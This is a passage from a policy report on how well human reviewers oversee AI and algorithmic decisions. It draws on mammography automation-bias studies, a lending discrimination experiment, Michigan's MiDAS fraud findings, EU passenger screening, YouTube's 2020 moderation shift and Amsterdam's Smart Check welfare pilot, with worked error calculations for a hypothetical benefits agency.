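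These figures probably exaggerate the problem in hospitals, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI system and 30 percent of those in the main set were wrong. For such reasons, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the numbers directly to practice. The experiment also compared right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so it cannot show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

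Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, filled that gap by using a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Their eyes also settled less often on these images.

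The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 21 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think people may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to notice a cancer the tool hasn't marked. The study was a small pilot, and the reading with AI always came second, so some of the change could have other causes.

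If caseworkers behave similarly, a missing flag could make them more likely to overlook a wrongful refusal. The agency's check leaves 900 wrongful refusals unflagged. If caseworkers read every refusal, but the missing flags lowered their detection rate on these 900 from 71 to 39 percent, they would find 351 of them instead of 639.

In some experiments, experience protects overseers from being misled by AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. For senior trainees, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 percent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted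 detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly swayed inexperienced readers, while the most experienced readers rated as many scans normal as before. But the British screening readers were experienced too, and a Milan study summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* found that radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

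AI support can also help. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 examinations and detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it. All of these studies used small sets of images with many cancers or many AI errors. Both are rare in real screening, where the bigger problem may be that people ignore good advice from the AI.

In a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and radiologists then decided whom to recall for further tests. DOTmed reports that they recalled 14.2 percent of the women flagged by one radiologist alone but 4.6 percent of those flagged by the AI alone, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. In the same trial, one radiologist plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, according to AuntMinnie's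 *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

If an agency tells its caseworkers to be more sceptical of an AI system, they may accept fewer of its wrong outputs but also reject more of its correct ones. Caseworkers need to be sceptical specifically of the outputs that are likely to be wrong.

### Overseers and discrimination

Mammograms have a correct answer that a biopsy or later examinations can confirm. Discrimination is harder to test, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an unusually large experiment on it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, published the results in 2024. The experiment had three stages:

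1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, and they also received a loan and chose how much to repay.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking and showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants. In each pair they had to choose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic one.

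The professionals gave the fair AI no more weight than the discriminatory, generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI and became an advantage for men with the generic AI, which itself strongly favoured men. The generic AI also favoured Germans and led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

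These effects did not require the professionals to obey the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But weak influence adds up if it always pushes in the same direction. If recommendations change one choice in 20, they change 500 in 10,000, and an auditor looking at one overseer's choices might not notice.

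The researchers had told participants that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This is relevant to the EU's AI Act, which, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. They add that this bias also has causes outside a provider's control, such as how the deployer organises the work. The experiment tested a warning about the AI's bias rather than the overseer's own, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings to help much.

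The incentives may explain part of the result. Participants earned money according to how well their chosen applicant performed, and nothing for being fair. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Employers that reward recruiters for performance create similar pressure, which makes the experiment more realistic, but it cannot show how people oversee an AI when fairness is their job. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

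The researchers measured average tendencies and did not label individual recommendations as wrong, so the experiment has no correction rate like the one for mammograms. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the same difficulty in court, because proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is often hard or impossible to establish.

### Judges and police officers

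Judges who use risk scores rarely learn the right answer either. If a judge keeps a man in custody because a tool rates him as dangerous, no one finds out what he would have done if released.

Judges in the Basque Country have a tool called EPV-R, which estimates the risk of severe violence against a partner. Its designers made it for the police, and the courts adopted it later. The EDPS, citing research by Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2025), reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and that in some instances they followed the tool's advice without evaluating it critically. Unlike the experiments, this account describes real courts, but it doesn't include how many wrong scores judges followed or corrected. It is therefore weaker evidence of how well people oversee AI than the mammography studies.

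According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish police tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. This may be automation bias, but an agreement rate alone can't prove it. If the tool is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, officers who override exactly those 5 have the same agreement rate as officers who override 5 at random. But the random overrides correct, on average, only one error in 20 and make about 5 percent of the right assessments wrong. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to examine which cases the officers overrode.

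### Twelve assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. Each could fail in the benefits agency.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Work patterns change, and many claimants now have several employers |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | The stranger's income record looks ordinary |
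| Automation does not influence human judgement | The caseworker sees the refusal before she opens the file |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | She confirms whatever appears on the screen |
| Operators have the authority to decide | She fears blame if she overrides the system and it was right |
| People and machines work better together | She overrides good refusals and accepts bad ones |
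| Operators have suitable means to override the system | Reopening a claim takes half an hour and several forms |
| Explanations improve oversight | A tidy explanation makes the wrong income look convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Managers skip tests because caseworkers will catch the errors |
| Operators know what to do | No guideline tells her when to reverse a refusal |
| Operators are able to do the task | It is her hundredth file of the day |
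| Operators have fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

Experiments provide much more evidence about some of these assumptions than others. The radiology studies contradict the assumption that automation leaves human judgement unchanged. The meta-analysis contradicts the assumption that humans and AI work better together, at least on average when the task is to choose between fixed options. Authority, override tools and workload vary by workplace, so laboratory studies provide little evidence about them. For example, a caseworker who spots an error but isn't allowed to reopen the claim would do well in an experiment, but couldn't correct the error for the claimant.

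### Remedies and the evidence for them

Designers often respond to poor oversight by showing people more about the AI's reasoning or how confident it is. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average, but results vary between individual studies. The EDPS cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the view that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, and Bansal and colleagues (2021) for the finding that explanations can increase it. It also describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate.

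**Time.** The EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time, citing aviation work by Cummings (2017), who argues that time pressure worsens automation bias. This is a good reason not to rush overseers, but it doesn't show that extra time eliminates the bias. Flags also take time to review. In the British screening study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for images with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

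**Training on known errors.** *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, which the EDPS cites, found that people operating a simulated industrial process with an automated aid showed less automation bias if they had experienced the aid's failures during training. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made them more trusting. The benefits agency could train caseworkers on past wrongful refusals, including some that used another person's income. The agency would have to test whether this works for claims, and for how long.

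A caseworker could record her own decision before seeing the system's. The EDPS says that this can reduce automation bias and helps to detect it, since the agency can count how often she abandons a correct decision after seeing a wrong one. She may still defer to the system afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their ratings for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

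Deciding first also uses up most of the time that automation saves. The agency could hardly do this for 100,000 claims, but it might be able to for the 6,000 that its check flags.

**Planted errors.** Airport software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends this method, called threat image projection, because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare. It gives no figures on how much detection improves, so the case that the method solves this problem rests mostly on plausibility.

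An agency could measure how well its caseworkers catch errors by inventing claimants, giving each a file with a known right answer, and mixing these files into the caseworkers' queue. If caseworkers reversed 60 out of 100 planted wrongful refusals, the agency could be 95 percent confident that their true rate for such files lay between about 50 and 70 percent. It could also plant correct decisions to measure how often caseworkers wrongly reverse them. Without such a test, the agency would be guessing at its reviewers' accuracy, though the results would apply only to the kinds of error it planted.

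### A better check or better reviewers

Suppose the agency has done this and found that its reviewers reverse 60 percent of the wrongful refusals they see. Its check flags 1,100 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals, along with 4,900 correct decisions. The reviewers therefore correct 660 wrongful refusals. The other 1,340 stand, of which reviewers confirmed 440 and never saw 900.

The number corrected is a product:

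corrected = 2,000 × c × r

where c is the share of wrongful refusals that the check flags, here 0.55, and r is the share of those that reviewers reverse, here 0.60. One more percentage point on c corrects 12 more refusals, and one more point on r corrects 11. Improving the weaker of the two always helps slightly more per point. If the reviewers were like the inexperienced radiologists and reversed only 20 percent, a point on c would be worth just 4 refusals and a point on r would still be worth 11.

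Even perfect reviewers would leave 900 wrongful refusals in place, because they never see those cases. Adding the payroll check would leave fewer, 854, even if reviewers still corrected only 60 percent of the wrongful refusals they saw. The check would catch 90 percent of the 900, so reviewers would see 1,910 wrongful refusals and correct 1,146.

The calculation so far does not include correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. The queue contains 4,900 correct decisions, and if reviewers wrongly changed more than about 13.5 percent of them, they would create more errors than they removed. The table is based on an assumed rate of 10 percent.

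| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals that stand | Correct decisions spoiled | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, reviewers reverse 60% | 1,340 | 490 | 1,830 |
| One check, reviewers reverse 80% | 1,120 | 490 | 1,610 |
| Payroll check added, 5% false alarms | 854 | 956 | 1,810 |
| Payroll check added, 1% false alarms | 854 | 583 | 1,437 |
| Payroll check with 1% false alarms, reviewers reverse 80% | 472 | 583 | 1,055 |

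A payroll check that raises many false alarms barely lowers total errors. It also nearly doubles the reviewers' queue, from 6,000 files to about 11,500, so the same staff have about half as much time for each file. In that case, improving the reviewers is better, unless the agency cares much more about wrongful refusals than about its other errors. If the payroll check raises few false alarms, it reduces both total errors and wrongful refusals more than improving the reviewers does.

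A payroll comparison could well be that precise, at least for mismatched names, and it might also raise r. A caseworker who receives an unexplained flag on the stranger's income record has to work out what might be wrong with a file that looks normal. A payroll entry showing that the claimant never worked for that employer would give her a specific fact to confirm, perhaps with one phone call.

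## Records of systems in use and interviews with those who run them

Wage data from employers can show that an agency wrongly refused a claim, but only if the agency interprets the data correctly. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency had such data, but its software still wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Unlike laboratory experiments, records of systems in use cover real claimants and real losses. But agencies rarely run two arrangements side by side, so it is usually impossible to tell how people alone, or better software, would have done in the same cases.

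### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan introduced the software, called MiDAS, to make its unemployment agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue (University of Michigan, 2024). Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project for unemployed workers, told the radio network Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and also decided cases from as early as 2007.

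In about two thirds of the cases that the state later reviewed, the software had made the fraud finding alone. In the rest, it had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The review covered findings that claimants had not appealed, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed |
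|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

An earlier and better-known figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported that 93 percent of the findings in a first review were wrong. That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017), so the 85 percent figure is more complete.

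In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may have correctly detected these overpayments but wrongly classified them as fraud. A wage record shows what an employer paid, but not whether a claimant lied or misunderstood a form.

In other cases the software misread wages, because employers reported them by quarter while people claim benefits by the week. For example, if a cook earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the software would spread her wages evenly at $500 a week, and she would seem to have hidden eight weeks of income. In May 2017, about halfway through reviewing the cases that staff had worked on, the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of them. It attributed 72 percent of those reversals to averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment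 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

MiDAS therefore had information from outside the claimant's file, as the payroll check in the benefits agency would, and still got these cases wrong. The agency needed to know which weeks each person had worked. Someone could have programmed the software to request those dates from the employer before accusing anyone, so the failure does not show that only a person could have avoided it. MiDAS checked claimants rather than its own findings, and its record shows what can happen when people stop reviewing cases and no working self-check replaces them.

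The investigators' results are harder to interpret. A reversal rate of 44 percent is very high for cases that a person had supposedly examined, though it is about half the rate for software alone. The difference doesn't show how many errors the investigators caught, because the review included only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and left out every accusation that an investigator had dismissed. Suppose that 85 percent of the accusations sent to investigators were wrong, as with those that the software settled alone, and that investigators never dismissed a correct one. They would have had to dismiss about 86 percent of the wrong accusations to reach a reversal rate of 44 percent. If only 44 percent of the accusations were wrong when investigators received them, they may have dismissed none. The published figures fit both possibilities, and the agency did not assign cases to investigators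 at random.

Appeals exposed very few of the errors. Claimants' appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7 percent, while nobody had appealed the other 62,784. An agency that judged MiDAS by its successful appeals would have missed most of the wrong findings. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, and claimants' lawyers drew attention to the problem, and Levin requested the state's inquiry.

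The agency announced that only trained staff had made fraud findings since August 2015. John Philo, of a legal centre that represented claimants, disputed this, telling Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". An outsider can hardly settle such a dispute, because the file may look the same whether an employee examined a finding or merely clicked through it.

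The state said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan. A check before the penalty protects a household that has lost its income much better than a correction that late.

None of these figures measures how often Michigan's human adjudicators were wrong before MiDAS. People may have made many mistakes too. In the year to September 2016, after the agency says it had stopped automated findings, administrative judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions that came before them. But people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, and they often bring facts the agency had not seen, so the 41 percent is not a fair estimate of the staff's error rate. It is also weak evidence about whether the old procedure was better.

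### Matching air passengers

The EU's system for screening air passengers has produced wrong matches at almost the same rate as MiDAS, but the law requires a person to review each match before the authorities act on it. Airlines send passengers' booking data, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the data with databases to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* cites the provisions that require the review of each match to be individual and non-automated.

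A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in June 2022 (*Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19). EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* reports that the Court cited European Commission figures in which five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis were wrongly identified. That error rate is 83 percent, compared with 85 percent for the software-only findings in Michigan.

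EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, considers this ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable for its purpose, but the share of wrong matches does not quite establish that. Almost any test for something very rare will flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose the police have good reason to stop 100 of a million passengers, and the software finds all 100 but also flags 500 others. Five out of six matches are wrong, yet the software has flagged only one innocent passenger in 2,000, and staff have to examine 600 people instead of a million. This would be quite a good way to narrow the search but an unacceptable basis for stopping people.

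The further harm to innocent passengers then depends on the review. If the staff in this example reject all 500 wrong matches, no innocent passenger suffers further consequences. If they wrongly confirm a tenth of those matches, they pass 150 names to the police, 50 of them belonging to innocent passengers. Reviewers as easily swayed as the radiologists in the mammography experiment would wrongly confirm far more.

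The Court treated the review in the same way. Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes its finding, in paragraph 124, that whether the system is appropriate "essentially depends" on staff properly verifying the automated results. The Court therefore set requirements for the review itself:

- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, to prevent discrimination and to avoid passing on false matches (paragraph 205).
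- The rules must contain objective criteria for deciding whether a match is valid (paragraph 206).
- The units must document the reviews so that they can monitor their own work (paragraph 207).
- After the administrative procedure, the people affected must be able to decide, knowing the relevant facts, whether to go to court (paragraph 210).

*A Directive altered beyond recognition* is the source for the last requirement and the one about objective criteria. The Court also narrowed the system's reach by barring member states from processing the data of passengers on flights within the EU when there is no genuine terrorist threat, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

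The passenger system is the best example so far of human review that seems to have worked, since staff discarded most of the software's wrong results. But the five-in-six figure comes from the reviewers themselves. Any real suspect they dismissed counts as a false alarm, and nobody knows how many suspects the software never flagged. No comparison group of matches went to another program instead of to staff. Software that compared dates of birth might have discarded some of the same matches. The Court did not have to decide whether a second program could do the reviewers' job, because the law already required human review.

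Michigan's system and the passenger system had nearly the same share of wrong flags, but Michigan penalised people, while the passenger system, at least on paper, had staff examine the flags first. An agency should therefore ask what will happen to a flagged person in the next hour or week before it decides how accurate the flag must be.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020, YouTube reduced its human review of flagged videos. Normally its software detects videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers. YouTube says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that these reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, YouTube could either remove only as many videos as the remaining staff could review, and leave more harmful videos online, or let software remove videos without review and accept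 more mistakes.

YouTube chose the second option. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that it removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, and that its software detected 95 percent of them first. Reviewers had been what Baum and Laux call a gate, because a flagged video stayed up until someone confirmed the flag. For many videos they now became a switch, meaning they could reverse a removal only after the uploader appealed.

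| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* is the source for the first quarter's removals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* is the source for the numbers of appeals and the reinstatements for the second quarter. YouTube gave the success rates. Removals rose by 87 percent, from 6.1 to 11.4 million, although YouTube said they more than doubled. The increase is smaller still compared with the second quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 9 million videos, over 87 percent of which software had flagged first.

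The success rate of appeals doubled, which suggests that the removals had become less accurate. YouTube said it expected this. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

The true error rate is still very uncertain. At least 1.4 percent of the removals were wrong by YouTube's own standards. If the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, half of all removals, or 5.7 million videos, would have been mistakes. That is very unlikely, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But about 97 percent of the removals were never appealed, and some uploaders may not have bothered even when the removal was wrong. YouTube's reviewers could have estimated the error rate to within about 3 percentage points by examining only 1,000 randomly chosen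 removals.

Even an exact error rate would not prove that YouTube's shift to automation was a mistake. YouTube wanted to keep harmful videos offline, and the extra removals must have included many videos that broke its rules. Judging the decision would require knowing how many harmful videos would have stayed up with fewer removals, and how much harm they would have done. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded, so a comparison with the previous quarter does not isolate the effect of automation.

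YouTube limited the damage from wrong removals. It normally gives a channel a strike, which is a formal penalty, for breaking the rules. During this period, it gave no strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. A benefits agency could apply the same principle by using software to request another document from a claimant, but letting only a caseworker stop her payments. The comparison is limited because a claimant may not be able to wait a week for rent, whereas a creator can usually wait that long for a video to return.

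### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam had much more time to prepare than YouTube. The city checks welfare applications for mistakes, and a caseworker sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. According to figures from a city adviser, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019 the city developed an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

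Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's Smart Check system, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual characteristics.

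*Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that leaving out such characteristics is not enough, because an algorithm can be biased on gender or migration background without using either. TNO helped write a guideline on fair profiling algorithms that the Dutch standards body published in June 2026, three years after Amsterdam's pilot.

In the system described in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, people made most of the decisions. After the algorithm flagged an application, an enforcement employee first checked whether an investigation was worthwhile, a second employee carried it out, and someone from another department decided on the benefit. The city also gave staff training and written instructions against relying too much on the algorithm.

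Before using Smart Check on new applications, the city tested it on older ones from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications to find out which flags were right, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model in four ways:

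| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but worse for Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. This is a real example of the conflict between groups A and B. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

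The developers then changed the weights of the training cases. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, they did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the two groups. The model also appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city announced in the public register that the model could identify applications worth investigating better than staff could.

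The pilot began in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 live applications. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the old procedure at finding applications with errors. The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that it also disadvantaged parents, a group the city had not examined.

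Part of the explanation is that more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. A threshold suited to the training cases flags far too many people when applied to everyone caseworkers screen. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

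Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men. The rate for women would then be 18.3 percent. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 8 percent of the time. The city could have continued the pilot to find out whether chance explained the gap, and the project manager wanted another 12 months, but a possibly discriminatory system would have subjected more applicants to investigation in the meantime. Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible city official, stopped the pilot in November 2023.

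It is unclear whether the pilot had a proper comparison group. According to the account republished by the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application in parallel with the algorithm. But Lighthouse Reports, describing its own methods, says the algorithm fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the second account is right, the judgement that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers rests on figures from an earlier period with different applicants. In either case, people decided which answers were correct, and the city admitted that its criteria for what deserved investigation left room for interpretation.

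After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its own test had found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants too often, the same groups that did worse under Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, called this "a bit like no decision", because the old procedure has biases too. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Ending the pilot protected applicants from an algorithm that had failed its test, but there is no evidence that ending it reduced discrimination overall.

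Some critics would have rejected Smart Check even if it had passed. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some characteristics, including age, and then called for the whole experiment to end. It thought it disproportionate to screen every applicant when only about 3 percent of applications are fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, warned that equal rates for migrants and non-migrants could still hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such groups would often be too small to test reliably.

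The fairness tests worked better than anything in Michigan. They found a problem within months, after fewer than 1,600 live applications, whereas MiDAS ran for almost two years. But the tests relied on people, so they were not self-checks in the full sense. Experts reinvestigated old cases to provide the right answers, officials chose the measure of fairness, and an elected politician ended the project. A monitor could have suspended the algorithm automatically when the gap for women passed a limit, but it would not have detected the gap for parents, because nobody had set it to check that group.

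### What developers and users told FRA

Most organisations take fewer precautions than Amsterdam did, judging by *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews with developers of AI systems, organisations that use them, and independent experts. The interviews covered systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden that support decisions on asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI did not yet apply when the interviews took place.

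None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most focused on data protection and many on bias, but hardly anyone mentioned the rights most specific to their field. Nobody in education brought up the right to education, and nobody in policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. Developers who know little about these rights are likely to leave them out of their self-checks.

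Interviewees said they relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. Some gave it as a reason why their system should not count as high-risk, since a person could override the result. But a representative of one organisation that had developed a system for social insurance claims said that although staff formally make the decision, one could also argue that they just press a button and accept what the AI suggests.

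Several measures combined self-checks with human oversight. Some systems flagged results that might be inaccurate so that staff could review them. In another technique FRA lists, developers deliberately set a system to produce more false positives and tell users they have done so, to keep them from trusting it too much. This resembles the fictional weapons in airport X-rays, but these false alarms concern real people.

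Other measures did not change what an overseer could know or do. Some organisations, for example, told staff clearly that they had final responsibility, which risks turning them into what Elish and Hwang call liability sponges.

FRA found that in most cases it was unclear why an organisation had chosen a measure, how well it worked, or whether anyone had tested it. This finding matters most for the choice between self-checks and human oversight, because an organisation that has tested neither cannot know which of them protects people better. The study records what interviewees said about their systems. FRA did not test the systems or count wrong decisions, so the study cannot show which protects people better either. Its 38 interviews also cannot show how common a practice is across the EU.

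Some organisations had no way to measure their errors. One asylum authority used AI to find information in hearings that might interest the security services. A user described the reports to those services as "a one-way ticket" because the authority received no feedback on them. It therefore could not learn which reports had been useful and which had cast suspicion on harmless people. A developer of another asylum tool kept the training data strictly separate from the data in live use. This protects privacy, but it also meant the team could not test for discrimination by checking whether the tool's results depended on characteristics such as ethnicity.

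Where tests did exist, people disagreed about the results. One organisation used a system to assess prisoners for risks such as reoffending and violence, and reported that two audits had found no bias in the system's variables. But an expert told FRA that the system seemed to systematically rate Roma prisoners as higher risks. FRA does not settle the dispute. Both statements could be true, because auditors may find nothing wrong with each variable and still overlook the variables' combined effect on a group.

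Recruitment was the field with the most experience of bias tests. One expert described a test for hidden clues to gender in applicants' profiles. The developers remove the gender entry and train a model to guess it from the remaining data. If the model succeeds, the profile still contains clues, such as certain hobbies or job titles, that a recruitment system could use to discriminate. Software can run this test without data on which applicants deserve the job. But a weak model can miss clues, and the expert warned that removing one bias can strengthen another, especially for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Another developer wanted to test for ethnic bias but had no data on ethnicity, which applicants rarely state. It used nationality instead, but admitted that this was a poor substitute.

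### What affected people said

FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, six about each of three uses of AI. FRA stresses that their views are not representative, but they include considerations that error rates do not measure.

Six parents discussed software that assesses children's reading. Most saw advantages, such as more individual support and more impartial judgements, but several worried about discrimination. A parent in Sweden doubted that AI could tell a reading mistake from a regional dialect. Another wanted a teacher always to make the final decision. One school authority had sent parents a letter calling the AI's analyses "completely objective". There was no formal procedure for complaining about the results.

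The six jobseekers also disagreed about whether AI would reduce recruiters' prejudices, as some hoped, or reinforce them, as most feared. They wanted people to stay involved, partly because they thought an interview reveals things about a person that documents do not. That claim is about accuracy and could be tested. A Dutch participant did not want to have a conversation only with a computer, and that objection would remain even if the computer chose better candidates.

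Larger surveys suggest attitudes depend on the task. FRA cites a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,400 Europeans, in which 57 percent had a negative view of using digital technologies, including AI, to select job applicants. For social security benefits, 62 percent thought recent digital technologies had a positive effect and 22 percent a negative one. But the question about benefits covered everything from looking up information online to having payments stopped automatically, so the answers do not show that most people would accept being refused benefits by a machine.

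The last six participants discussed a system that estimates whether a report of theft or burglary to the police is false. One said the police may be biased too, but that dealing with a person was still preferable. Five of the six could imagine useful applications of AI in policing. Their main worry was secrecy, and one participant in Spain asked how she could complain about a system if she did not know it existed. An expert doubted that the police told people about it. If the system wrongly marks a burglary victim's report as false, she may therefore never learn why the police lost interest. She would then not appeal, and the police would lose a chance to discover the error.

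## Where the law requires a person

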